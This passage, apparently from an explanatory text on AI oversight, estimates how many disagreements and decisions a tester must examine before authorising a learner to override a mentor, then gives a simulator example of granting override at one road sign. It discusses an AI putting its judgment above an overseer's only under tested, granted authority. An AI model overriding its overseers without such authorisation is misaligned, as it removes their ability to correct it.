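The evidence for the first row can take many decisions to collect. Suppose the learner is right in 63% of disagreements, and a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good. Overriding then helps on balance if the learner is right more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level, a tester must determine who was right in about 90 disagreements, which takes roughly 1,200 decisions to collect. If a wrong override does 1.5 times as much harm, the learner has to be right more than 60% of the time, and the tester needs about 1,600 disagreements,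 or 21,000 decisions. The tester has to test each kind of situation separately.

A simulator makes some cases much easier to settle. A tester can send the learner through the right exit at the red sign 50 times, see it reach junction 8 every time, and ask mentor A for a second opinion. The tester can then authorise the learner to override B only at that sign. On a real road where nobody has taken that exit, the learner can tell B about the failed runs and decline the turn until someone has checked where the other exit leads.
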